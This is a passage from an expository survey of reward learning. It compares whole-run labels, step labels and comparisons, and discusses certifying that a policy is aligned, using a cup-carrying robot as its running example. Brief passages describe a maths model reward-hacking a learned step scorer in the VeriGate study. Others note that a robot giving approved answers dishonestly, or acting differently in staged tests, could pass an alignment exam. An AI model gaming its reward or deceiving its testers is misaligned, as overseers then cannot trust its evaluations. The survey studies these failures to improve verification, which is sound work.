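C_sa = the largest value of d^π(s, a) / d^μ(s, a) over all steps, states s and actions a.

At each step, the new policy goes left with probability 1 and the old policy did so with probability 0.5, so C_sa is 2. Low values are good in both cases.

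A learner with step labels needs only a low C_sa, since every run that went left at step seven helps to estimate the reward for doing so. With one label per run, it is less clear that a low C_sa is enough, because a reward model could predict the totals well on average and still be badly wrong about the always-left run, which hardly ever occurred. The simplest proofs account for this by multiplying the average squared error by C_traj.

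### Why totals can be enough

A reward model that adds up step scores can't be wrong about one run alone. Let m be its average error on the total over random runs, and let u₁ to u₁₀ be half the difference between its errors for left and for right at each step. The average squared error over random runs is then

m² + u₁² + … + u₁₀²,

and the error on the always-left run is m + u₁ + … + u₁₀. The square of a sum of 11 numbers is at most 11 times the sum of their squares. The squared error on the always-left run is therefore at most 11 times the average, instead of 1,024 times.

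A general version of this argument comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They fit a reward model to the total rewards of n trajectories by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √(C_sa log(|R|/δ) / n)

where J is the true expected return, Ĵ is the return that the reward model predicts, H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate rewards, and c is a constant.

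The proof relies on the state containing everything that matters for what follows. Given a state that the data policy often visits, the steps before it and the steps after it vary independently, so if the model's error on the total is always small, its error on each part must be nearly the same every time. These two errors can still be in opposite directions. For example, the model may give half a point too much for gripping a tray before the state and half a point too little for setting it down after. But the errors cancel for every run through that state, including runs that combine a familiar beginning with an unfamiliar ending. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and they can be at most C_sa times as common under the new policy.

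The theorem assumes that the trajectories come independently from one policy, that each label is the trajectory's exact total reward, that these totals lie between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is among the candidates. Jia and colleagues then use the fitted model to fill in the missing step rewards and run any ordinary offline algorithm on the result. In this simple form, the data have to cover every policy the algorithm might choose, though with a pessimistic learner they only have to cover the best one.

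Even with step rewards, coming within ε of the best return can take about C_sa/ε² trajectories. With only trajectory totals, the theorem gives about H³C_sa/ε², leaving out constants and logarithms. Whole-run feedback is therefore no harder "up to polynomial factors", meaning that the extra factor is a power of H instead of something like 2^H. This factor can still be large. For the ten choices, H³C_sa is 2,000, which is larger than the old figure of 1,024, and the new bound only becomes smaller at 12 steps. At 50 steps it is smaller by a factor of several billion, but H³ alone is 125,000.

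The guarantee also concerns expected return, and pushing past one person in ten lowers the cup robot's return by only 0.001 points per run. To guarantee an error smaller than that, the bound would require over two billion runs. The worst-case bound for step rewards would require about 90 million, so neither theory is useful in practice for an action this rare.

### From totals to comparisons

Jia and colleagues extend the result to pairs of trajectories that a Bradley-Terry judge compares. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, and the bound now covers the error in the predicted difference between two policies. It has the same dependence on H and C_sa, multiplied by

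V e^(2V)

where V is the largest possible return in units of the judge's noise. This factor is 7.4 if V is 1, and about 1,210 if V is 3, as for the cup robot. The number of comparisons grows with its square, which is 55 in the first case and 1.5 million in the second.

The bound is polynomial in H only if V stays fixed. If longer runs allow larger returns, V grows with H, and so does the factor that is exponential in V. Jia and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model rather than to their proof. It is a worst-case figure, like the similar factor in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee.

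### The exact price of one label per run

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study how much of the extra data needed with trajectory-level feedback is unavoidable when the labels are noisy totals. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each trajectory has one label whose expected value is the trajectory's return. Their algorithm needs about H⁴C_sa/ε² trajectories, with C_sa measured for the best policy only. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general. For per-step rewards, they cite a lower bound of H³/ε².

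The fourth power looks worse than the third power in Jia and colleagues' theorem, but the scales differ. Returns run up to H in one paper and up to 1 in the other. Dividing all returns by H turns H⁴/ε² into H²/ε². (No step can then earn more than 1/H, a restriction that Jia and colleagues do not impose.)

Ren and Xie's hardest case has one state per step, two actions and no randomness in its transitions, much like the ten choices above. Exploration and poor coverage therefore can't explain the extra factor of H, which comes entirely from combining H rewards into one label. But a run with step rewards carries H labels, so step feedback also needs at least H⁴/ε² labels in its worst case. This comparison is rough because the two bounds come from different hard problems, but it suggests that the theoretical advantage of step labels is modest if someone has to supply each one.

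For Bradley-Terry comparisons, Ren and Xie obtain the same leading dependence on H and C_sa, multiplied by constants that depend on the judge. They treat the choice model as fixed, so they do not count those constants as part of the dependence on H, although longer runs allow larger differences in return.

### When every step has to succeed

All these results assume that a run's value is the sum of the values of its steps. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a run is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose only one of the two actions works at each of the ten steps. A random run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, so almost every whole-run label is 0. Comparisons don't help either, because both runs fail in 99.8% of random pairs and the judge calls a tie. But a single run with a right-or-wrong label on every step would reveal all ten correct actions.

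Ren and Xie prove that for tasks of this kind, any offline learner may need a number of trajectories that grows as 2^H, even when C_sa is at most 2.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about sums. The all-or-nothing value can be written as a sum by awarding the full point at the last step, provided the state records what has happened so far. But then the state at step ten contains the entire history, and very few runs have a perfect history, so C_sa rises to 1,024. Jia and colleagues point out that the same thing happens with language models when each word counts as an action, because the state is all the text so far.

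People may well judge some robot tasks by whether any step failed. If one push makes a delivery unacceptable however well the robot handled the cup, adding up step scores is the wrong model. The mismatch grows with the length of the run. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the average score is 99 out of 100, but only 37% of runs have no failed step.

### Exploring without step rewards

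A learner that collects its own data has the further difficulty of finding the informative runs itself. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, first prove a favourable result for tasks with low coverability, which is the lowest C_sa that any one set of data could achieve against all the policies under consideration. Coverability is 2 for the ten choices. When it is low, the number of runs needed, each with one label, grows as H³/ε², and the same holds for comparisons if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model.

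Their algorithm fits the reward and the long-run values together. Fitting the reward first and then using it to explore can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck where its runs provide no new information. The usual training loop could have the same problem, since it also fits its reward model separately, though it explores differently.

In some specially constructed tasks, learning from total rewards takes far more runs than learning from step rewards, even though the tasks have only two steps and the learner knows how actions change the state. The reward depends on d features through a known kind of curve. About d²/ε² runs are enough with step rewards, but the number needed with totals grows exponentially in d.

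A toy version shows how much information can be lost by adding together the rewards from just two steps. Let x be how well an action matches an unknown direction, minus a threshold. Suppose the first step earns x, and the second earns 0 if x is positive and −x otherwise. The first reward always shows whether a change of action was an improvement. But the total is x when x is positive and exactly 0 otherwise, so most actions have the same total. If the action must lie within 60 degrees of the right direction to earn a positive total, a random guess succeeds one time in three with two features, about one time in 100 with 20 features, and about one time in 20 million with 100.

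The gap between trajectory and per-step feedback here does not come from trajectory length. Chen and colleagues measured difficulty by the simplicity of the reward's formula instead of coverage. Their positive result implies that the coverability coefficient is very high in these tasks, meaning coverage is poor, because otherwise total rewards would be enough. A simple formula can make up for poor coverage when the learner sees each step's reward, but it may not when the learner sees only the sum.

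### Tracing a bad result back to a step

The most pessimistic of these results concerns diagnosis. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether step t of a process was good or bad. The answer is at least

(1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) Δ²)

where ε is the sum of the two error rates that the test may have, Δ² measures how differently a good and a bad step leave the process, and η, which is below 1, is the share of that difference that survives each later step.

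Suppose a job is either on track or off track, and every later step switches it to the other state with 10% probability. Then η is 0.64. If Δ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, a test needs at least 70 outcomes when 10 steps remain, 6,100 when 20 remain, and 530,000 when 30 remain. If the process is run repeatedly from the same point and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of runs is worth at most ten independent ones.

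Emadi places this setting outside the scope of Jia and colleagues' theorem because coverage worsens exponentially with the length of the process. Jia and colleagues also ask a different question, which is how good a policy is overall. A step that leaves little trace in the outcome matters little to that question. In the example, a mistake 30 steps before the end changes the chance of success by at most 0.12 percentage points, so a learner judged only on final success loses very little by missing it.

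People may object to a step itself, even when it doesn't change the outcome. If a robot pushes someone on the way but still delivers the cup safely, a judge who sees only the final state can't detect the push, no matter how many runs they see. The bound applies to that judge, but someone who watches the whole run can see the push. This is a good argument for showing people a robot's whole run and not just its result.

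Emadi also works out a compromise between labelling every step and labelling none. Each intermediate check stops the loss of information, so the hardest step to assess is the one furthest from the next check. Evenly spaced checks are best if every stage loses information at the same rate; otherwise, the checks should be closer together where the loss is faster.

### What a step score should measure

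Step feedback avoids these barriers only if its scores add up to the right thing. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage under any fixed policy μ is a safe choice. For every policy π,

J(π) = J(μ) + the expected sum of μ's advantages along a run of π.

Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, maximising the sum of these advantages also maximises the return. This holds even if μ is a bad policy, as long as it stays fixed.

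Asking people how well things will go from here means asking for the expected return after the action, and adding up those answers can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose two routes have three steps each. The first earns 2 at its first step and nothing afterwards, and the second earns 1 at its last step. Accurate answers are 2, 0 and 0 on the first route and 1, 1 and 1 on the second, so the worse route has the higher sum because its one reward is counted three times. If μ takes each route half the time, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 at the first step and 0 afterwards, so their sums rank the routes correctly.

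An engineer with a simulator can also estimate such advantages from whole-run labels by starting many runs from the same state and action and following μ from there. This gives step feedback without anyone labelling individual steps, but it requires many more runs.

### Experiments on control tasks

The broadest experimental comparison, by Metz and colleagues, covers ten control tasks: six with simulated walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm, and three in driving. They tested ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. Each data set had 10,000 segments or descriptions, and a program with access to the true reward supplied all the feedback.

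Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. In three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the experts that supplied the data. In other tasks, such as the swimmer and the four-legged Ant, the policies were much worse than those trained on the true reward.

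Of the six feedback types, descriptions are the closest to step labels, because each one scores a single typical state-action pair. They were also least affected when the researchers added noise, while the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. But the program derived each description from the true rewards of many steps, so this result is weak evidence for step labels given by people.

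A reward that correlated well with the true one did not reliably produce a better policy. The Humanoid robot did nearly as well as an expert with poorly correlated rewards, while Ant did badly with well-correlated ones. A type of feedback that recovers the step scores more accurately may therefore still lead to a worse policy. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single feedback type for HalfCheetah, but did no better than an average type for the walking robot Walker2d.

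Christiano and colleagues had run a narrower test in 2017, replacing each comparison with the true total reward of a clip. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, even though totals contain more information. The researchers thought totals were hard to fit because the scale of the rewards varied widely. On Atari games, where they kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The 1-to-10 ratings in Metz and colleagues' study also have a limited scale, which may be why the ratings did relatively well.

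How reliably people give each kind of feedback may matter more than how much information it could provide in principle. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied this in simulation and with real people. They used the Boltzmann model, in which β sets how consistently a person chooses the better option, and fitted β separately for each kind of feedback. Overestimating people's consistency seriously harmed reward learning. If two clips' returns differ by 1, a person picks the worse clip with probability 27% when β is 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 when β is 10, so a learner that assumes the higher value may reject the true reward after one mistaken answer.

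They also found that demonstrations can be less informative than comparisons when the person performs the task badly, even though demonstrations seem to contain far more information. Step labels could also be less informative if people find single actions hard to judge, but the study didn't test that. The other two studies didn't have people judge the same robot behaviour using both comparisons and step labels either.

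### Step feedback in mathematical reasoning

Language models that solve mathematics problems provide evidence from another sequential task, in which the written solution is the trajectory and each line of reasoning is a step. Outcome supervision labels the final answer, and process supervision labels the steps.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), an early comparison, found that labels on steps and labels on final answers led to similar error rates on final answers. But correct reasoning required step labels, or a learned model that imitated them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) then collected about 800,000 human labels on single steps and used reward models to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with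 72.4% for one trained on final answers. The two models learned from different sets of solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

More recent work often replaces the human labels with scores from a learned model. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) starts from a method that writes several solutions to each problem, checks the answers by program, and reinforces the solutions that beat the group's average. If all the solutions in a group are wrong, the checks provide no training signal. This happens 92% of the time with groups of eight and a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts. After one pass through a standard set of training problems, about 40% of the problems still earned no reward.

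VeriGate uses the learned step scores only for those groups and relies on the checked answers otherwise. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the paper reports an average improvement of about 12% over training on answers alone. This figure averages the relative gains on six tests, and most of it comes from one test where the success rate rose from 6.67% to 10%, or one more problem solved out of 30. The absolute gains ranged from 0 to 3.6 percentage points and averaged 1.6. A smaller model gained 3 points on average.

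Using the step scores all the time was worse. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model on the product of these scores instead of on the checked answers, its success on one test fell from 71% to 31%. The model learned to write solutions that scored highly without being right. The scoring model used in training gave those solutions an average of 0.51, while a second scoring model not used in training gave them 0.03.

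The results fit the theory of all-or-nothing tasks, where step feedback is most valuable because nearly every run fails. They carry over only partly to robots, because a program can reliably check a final answer, whereas the verdict on a robot's run is itself a human judgement. VeriGate's step scores also came from a model rather than people, so its failures are better evidence about learned scores than about human labels.

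### What one label provides

The cup robot allows a more direct comparison. Labelling all 6,000 steps in 1,000 random pairs gave a standard error of 0.37 for the gap between waiting and pushing. Comparing the two trajectories in each of the same pairs gives a standard error of about 1.7.

Much of this difference comes from the assumed noise. The step labels had a typical error of 0.5 points, while the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to a judge whose estimate of each clip's return has a typical error of 1.28 points. If the step labels were equally noisy, their standard error would be 0.95, and 6,000 labels would provide only about three times as much information as 1,000 comparisons. Each comparison would then provide about twice as much information as each label.

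But only about 20 of the 6,000 steps take place at an occupied doorway. Labelling just those 20 would give the same estimate as labelling all 6,000, and no choice among the 1,000 comparisons could save nearly as much work. Step labels are therefore most efficient when the engineer already knows which steps matter, which is also when matched pairs are easiest to build.

In the table below, the entries on information and locating errors follow mostly from the form of the feedback. The entries on effort and bias come from separate studies of different tasks, so they are a weaker guide.

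| Feedback | Information per label | Human effort | Ability to locate an error | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of an unmatched pair | At most 1 bit, about the difference between two clips | One answer for two clips, typically 3 to 5 seconds for very short ones | Poor for one pair; improves with many varied pairs | Judging by where a clip ends as well as by what happens in it |
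| Comparison of a matched pair | At most 1 bit, nearly all of it about the chosen action | The same, plus the work of staging the pair | Good, if somebody chose the right action to test | As above; a short clip can also hide later consequences |
| Rating of a segment from 1 to 10 | At most 3.3 bits, less if most ratings are alike | One answer per clip, on a scale the person has to keep steady | Poor for one clip; improves with many varied clips | Standards that may drift; one extreme clip can squeeze the rest together |
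| Good-or-bad label on a step | At most 1 bit, all of it about that step | One key press, but up to one for every step | Good, if the label reaches the right step and the harm is already visible | More praise than criticism; late reactions; judging against the robot's past behaviour |

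## Whether comparisons can certify that a policy is aligned

A certificate needs a definition of what it certifies. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a policy π ε-value aligned if, in every state s,

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε.

V\*(s) is the best expected return from s under the human's reward, and V^π(s) is the policy's expected return from s. Exact alignment means ε is 0.

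The condition applies to every state, so it is much stricter than a condition on average return. Suppose waiting again scores 1, and the cup robot is careful with every cup but still pushes past one person in ten. It loses only 0.001 points per run on average, but its expected return at an occupied doorway is 0.1 points below the best possible. With ε at 0.05, the robot would pass a test of its average return but fail the per-state condition.

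A person can use comparisons to test a robot's alignment in two ways. They can watch the robot's runs and judge them, as in training, or they can ask the robot which of two trajectories it prefers and check its reply against an answer they already know. Brown and colleagues liken the second method to a driving test, and look for the shortest set of questions that misaligned robots rarely pass and aligned robots rarely fail.

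### Asking the robot which trajectory it prefers

The exam assumes that the human's reward and the robot's reward are both weighted sums of the same features. Let w′ be the robot's weights, and let Φ(A) be the features added up along trajectory A, with discounting. The robot prefers A to B exactly when

w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0.

Each answer therefore puts w′ on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The weights on that side form a half-space.

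For the cup robot, let c be the reward weight on each careful handling step and p the weight on each push. The human's weights are c = 1 and p = −1. One question compares a careful lift with a careless one, with everything else the same, and a robot that answers correctly must have c > 0. A second compares a wait with a push, and a correct answer means p < 0. Any robot with these signs gains by careful handling and loses by pushing, so if it maximises its reward, it will handle every cup carefully and wait for everybody. Comparisons can't distinguish some rewards from each other, but this test only has to show that the robot's reward leads to the right behaviour, which doesn't require the exact weights.

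In a larger task, the tester needs one condition for every state s, every best action a and every worse action b, as judged by the human's reward:

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

Φ(s, a) is the features the robot can expect to collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the human's best policy. The weights that meet all these conditions form a region with flat sides, which Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope.

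Their proof that such weights imply alignment first shows that the human's best policy is also optimal for the robot. If w′ meets every condition, departing once from that policy always lowers the robot's return under its own reward, and a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal. Any other policy that is optimal for the robot must have the same values, and by those values every action b is strictly worse than a. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore never take an action that is worse under the human's reward.

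The inequality has to be strict to rule out ties. If all the robot's weights are 0, every trajectory gets the same score, so pushing people scores the same as waiting.

The tester can prepare the questions once and use them for every robot. Many of the conditions are usually redundant, so a program checks them one at a time and removes any that the others already imply. When actions have uncertain results, a single trajectory generally doesn't match the expected features, and the tester may have to invent trajectories and ask more questions.

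### How many questions the exam needs

Instead of working out the best questions, a tester could ask random ones. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, argue that a few comparisons then go a long way. If each answer rules out about half of the wrong rewards that remain, their number falls from J₀ to J after

k = log₂(J₀ / J)

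questions. Ten questions would leave about one wrong reward in 1,000.

The halving formula is too optimistic after the first few questions. A reward very close to the human's gives the same answer to almost every question, so a random question seldom rules it out. In the example with two weights, if the questions' feature differences point in all directions equally often, the average share of rewards left after k questions is 1/(k + 1). After ten questions this is 1 in 11, whereas the formula gives 1 in 1,024. The tester still doesn't need many questions, because they only have to rule out the rewards that lead to bad behaviour. Twenty random questions do this with a probability of 99%.

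Random questions also fail aligned robots. One question might compare a run with two careful steps and a push to a run with two careless steps and a wait. The human prefers the first, by 2 points to 1. A robot with weights c = 1 and p = −3 prefers the second and so fails, although it would never push anybody. If aligned robots' weights are spread evenly over the acceptable directions, about four in five of these robots would fail a test of twenty random questions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues had this problem when they added randomly generated questions to their tests, and almost no reward passed.

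If the comparisons were drawn from the cup robot's own runs, 100 random pairs would have an 80% chance of containing no push, in which case they would not test the sign of p.

### What the exam assumes about the robot

The proof requires a rational agent, one that always maximises some reward, and requires it to answer questions according to that same reward. The cup robot does not fit this description. A rational agent would wait for some people and push past others in the same doorway only if it valued the two actions equally, and then it would have to answer that it had no preference.

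A neural network that maps states to actions need not have any way of comparing two trajectories, and many trained policies have none. An engineer could run the comparisons on the reward model from training instead, but that would test only the reward model. The reward model might score waiting higher every time while the policy still pushed past one person in ten, perhaps because training stopped too early. Some methods train a policy from comparisons without a reward model, so even this test is not always possible.

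Brown and colleagues consider the shared linear features their biggest assumption, though they note that the features can be as complex as necessary and that a neural network could learn them. But if the robot's reward depends on something that no question varies, the answers give no information about it. Suppose the robot also gains from arriving early, and the exam shows only people who step aside after a second. The robot could answer every question correctly and still push past someone who stands there for a minute.

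The answers also have to be honest. A robot that had learned to give the approved answers would pass whatever it did afterwards.

### How well the exam worked

Brown and colleagues first tried the exam on small grid worlds where they knew the human's reward exactly. In one, a robot on an island earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each ordinary cell and 50 for each water cell. Two questions were enough to verify whether any rational robot was aligned. One tests whether it would rather finish than keep walking over ordinary cells, and the other whether it would rather cross ordinary cells than water. On random grid worlds, such exams made no mistakes, as the theory predicts.

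The researchers then dropped the assumption that the human's reward is known. In a simulated driving task, a program playing the human answered up to 100 comparisons. The researchers estimated the reward from these answers, then made exams from the questions in which one trajectory was better by at least ε, removing repeats. The best exams were 100% accurate, and one had only six questions. Answers beyond the first 50 added little.

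"Accurate" here means that the six questions predicted the robot's answers to other questions of the same kind. The researchers counted a robot's reward as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on all the suitable questions from a pool of more than 1,000. Like a reward model's accuracy, this agreement is different from low regret, and the researchers did not measure how the robots would have driven.

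In a pilot study with real human preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because the researchers aimed for a set in which about half the rewards were aligned. They judged whether a reward was aligned by checking whether one trajectory that was optimal for it looked reasonable. They acknowledge that this check ignores states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

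A tester who can build environments needs even fewer queries. The tester builds two, and in every state of each, the robot can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the human, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The gamble reaches the best state with probability 0.55 in the first environment and 0.65 in the second. A rational robot that stays in the first and gambles in the second must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. Brown and colleagues prove that two such environments can establish ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and reward. But the robot must give its whole policy in answer to each query, so a task with 1,000 states requires about 2,000 answers.

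### Judging the robot's own runs

Most robots can't take this exam, but any robot can produce runs for a person to judge. However, a comparison shows only which run is better, not whether either is acceptable. If the cup robot pushed past everybody, a judge comparing its runs at an occupied doorway would prefer the gentler pushes. The judge's verdicts could look the same for a robot that waits for everybody but sometimes stands too close.

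Better ways of comparing runs still don't certify that a policy is aligned. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) ranks AI agents with a program that prefers the run that makes progress sooner. When the program compared only task completion, about 75% of its comparisons were ties. Including progress reduced ties to about 35%, partly because the program could then rank one failed run above another. This helps to rank agents, but the preferred run may still have failed.

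A ranking can even hide a failure. In an example from the same paper, one agent completes all five tasks, while another completes four of them slightly faster and fails the fifth. Task-by-task comparisons favour the second agent four times out of five.

These comparisons lack a threshold for what is good enough. One way to supply it is to compare each of the robot's runs with a reference run that people have already accepted. If the reference is good enough, any run that is at least as good is too.

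The reference run and the robot's run should start from the same state, at an occupied doorway. Otherwise, careful handling of the cup could offset a push in the comparison.

Judging errors matter more in certification than in training, where they average out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a run that is one point worse than the reference still wins 27% of the time, and an equally good run loses half the time, so a single comparison cannot show whether a run is acceptable. Choosing a barely acceptable reference helps, because good runs will then beat it more reliably.

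A tester can also do without a reference and let judges answer "both bad", which adds an absolute judgement that both runs are unacceptable. If a judge picks a winner instead, the winner is presumably acceptable, but the loser may not be. To establish that every run is acceptable, the tester would need to add a "both fine" answer or have each run labelled separately.

### Checks on single actions

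A good-or-bad label on a step comes with a threshold, so it avoids the problem of relative judgements but not the problem of sampling. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the tester knows nothing else about the policy. A robot that chooses well with probability q > 0 in some state passes n checks there with probability qⁿ, which is never 0. The cup robot would pass ten checks at an occupied doorway 35% of the time. The same limit applies to comparisons of whole runs, because they are also samples of the robot's behaviour.

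This limit does not apply if the tester can read the policy's action probabilities. In a task with finitely many states, the tester then only has to check that the policy assigns zero probability to worse actions in every state. Many neural policies calculate these probabilities, but a robot with cameras has far too many states to check one by one.

Small faults can also add up. Suppose a judge accepts any action whose expected return is within 0.1 points of the best action's. A run of 50 steps could then lose 5 points even if every label is correct by that standard.

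Since a tester can't check every state, some tests concentrate on those where the choice of action matters most. Huang and colleagues introduced the idea of critical states in 2018. A state is critical if

Q\*(s, best action) − average of Q\*(s, a) over all actions > t

where the tester chooses t. Suppose that the cup robot chooses between two actions at each step, and that people now count a push as costing 10 points. The gap is 5 at an occupied doorway and 0.5 when the robot lifts the cup. With t at 1, the tester would check only the doorway.

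But the average can hide a rare danger. If a robot has 100 equally good ways to move and one that is 10 points worse, the gap is only about 0.1, and the test would skip that state.

Brown and colleagues tested robots at the states that are critical under the human's reward. The number of checks grew with the size of the grid world, even when the reward stayed equally simple, because many states were critical for the same reason. The results also depended heavily on t, since raising it reduced the number of checks but let more misaligned robots pass. Two other ways of choosing states did better. One, which uses short trajectories that would teach the reward efficiently, was almost always right. The other, which takes one state for each condition that defines the aligned reward polytope, needed fewer checks but passed more misaligned robots.

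### How much a clean record can establish

Although samples can't prove that a robot never pushes anybody, they can limit how often it does. If the robot pushes someone in a share q of its runs, the chance of seeing no push in n independent runs is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a robot pushes someone in 1 run in 1,000, the chance of seeing no push falls below 5% after 2,995 independent runs. A tester who watches about 3,000 runs and sees no push can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the robot pushes someone in fewer than 1 run in 1,000. The confidence describes the test, since a robot that pushes people at least that often would have at most a 5% chance of passing it.

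A robot has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. Even one that pushes someone in 1 run in 10,000 would pass only 74% of the time. If the robot pushes someone once during the test, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total to reach the same conclusion. The tester can't restart the test after each failure, because the present cup robot, which pushes someone in exactly 1 run in 1,000, would have an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

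Staging the encounter saves most of this work. About one run in 100 has a person in the doorway, so 1 push in 1,000 runs means the robot pushes past one person in ten. By the same formula, 29 staged encounters without a push are enough to show that it pushes past fewer than one in ten. This depends on knowing how often people stand in the doorway and on the robot treating a staged encounter like a real one.

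The result holds only for the policy that the tester watched, and for the same mix of situations. Further training produces a different policy, which needs a new test. A new building can also require a new test, because it can change how often each situation occurs. If the doorway there is occupied in half of all runs, a robot that pushes past one person in ten will push someone in one run in 20. The runs also have to be independent, so 3,000 clips cut from 100 runs would not count as 3,000 independent runs.

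The calculation assumes that the judge notices every push. If the judge misses one in five, the tester needs about 3,740 runs. Noisy comparisons with a reference run would make this much harder, because an acceptable robot would still lose some of them. Asking whether the robot pushed anybody in each run is simpler.

A clean record of ordinary runs is also not enough to meet the definition of alignment, because it describes the average run. The staged encounters directly test the policy's behaviour when the doorway is occupied, but not in any other state.

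### Bounds that allow for uncertainty about the reward

Judging whether a run is free of failures requires someone to define failure beforehand. Another approach learns the reward from comparisons and uses the remaining uncertainty about that reward to bound the policy's return. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents a version called Bayesian REX.

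The method trains a neural network to summarise each state in 64 features, then fixes the network. The reward is a weighted sum of those features. The method uses the Bradley-Terry model to draw many sets of weights, and sets that fit the comparisons better appear more often. It also runs the policy to estimate the average total of each feature. Applying each set of weights to these totals gives a range of possible returns, whose 5th percentile is a lower bound on the policy's return with 95% confidence. With 66 comparisons, drawing 100,000 sets of weights took about five minutes on a laptop.

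A test of this approach on Atari games used comparisons among 12 mediocre runs. The test also included a policy that does nothing, because a learned reward may give a little credit for every step the game lasts. Policies A and D came from early and late stages of ordinary training.

| Game and policy | Average predicted return | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, policy A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
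| Beam Rider, policy D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, policy A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, policy D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, policy trained on the likeliest reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing had the highest predicted return, but its low lower bound showed that it was a poor policy. In Breakout, doing nothing had a higher lower bound than policy A and a much higher one than the policy with the best true score. The best-scoring policy hit layers of bricks that no run in the comparisons had reached, so the comparisons provided no evidence about whether hitting them was good.

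The researchers then added one run of the best policy, ranked above all the others, and one run of doing nothing, ranked below them. The best policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the bound for doing nothing fell to −13.5. These two runs corrected the order, but someone had to suspect the do-nothing policy before they could rank it. Bayesian REX also did well on a subtler test in Beam Rider, where a person pretended to play by moving and shooting while avoiding the enemies. The bound for this run was 2.4, compared with 5.8 for good play and 4.5 for a poor but genuine attempt.

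The bounds are on an arbitrary scale, because the program fixes the overall size of the weights, so the tester still needs a reference to decide whether a bound of 31.5 is acceptable. The confidence level also depends on the choice model being right and the true reward being a weighted sum of the 64 features. The bound can also miss the effect of rare actions. If the tester estimates the cup robot's feature totals from 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes a push, and then even a huge penalty for pushing would leave the bound unchanged.

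Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the bound on a scale with a meaning. Their robots learn from demonstrations instead of comparisons, but the bound also comes from a range of possible rewards. For each reward, the program calculates

(V\* − V^π) / (V\* − V^random)

where V^random is the expected return of choosing every action at random. The result is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a random one. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when it is 95% confident that its own value is below a chosen limit. The program draws only a finite number of rewards, so it also allows for sampling error, using the same kind of arithmetic as for clean runs. With 59 draws, for instance, the largest value is a safe estimate of the 95th percentile, again with 95% confidence.

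In two simulated tasks with finitely many states, the robots almost always stopped at the right time for limits between 0.1 and 0.5. They continued to perform well until about 20% to 30% of the demonstrations were faulty. Eleven people then taught robots in the same two kinds of task, with the limit at 0.3. The participants had to demonstrate an action in about a quarter of the states, compared with 45% to 69% under two simpler stopping rules. They also rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

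Trinh and colleagues offer a second version for cases where a policy is already known to be safe. It tests whether the robot improves on that policy by a chosen percentage, much as a reference run sets a standard for single runs. Their formula divides the gain by the safe policy's return, which works only if that return is positive. If a safe robot takes 50 steps to reach its charger, for a return of −50, and a new one takes 5, the formula gives −90% even though the new robot is better.

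Both versions concern average return from the usual starting states, so a rare action can go undetected. A cup robot that handled every cup carefully but pushed past everybody would lose 0.01 points per run, while a random policy would lose about 1 point. The robot would score about 0.01, so it would pass even with the limit at 0.1.

Trinh and colleagues also calculate a separate bound for each state, but use it only to choose where to ask for the next demonstration. This reduced the share of states that needed a demonstration by about 13%. A tester could instead require the bound to be below ε in every state, which would be much closer to the definition of alignment. For the cup robot, the bound at an occupied doorway would then have to account for every plausible penalty for pushing, even if the robot rarely met anyone there.
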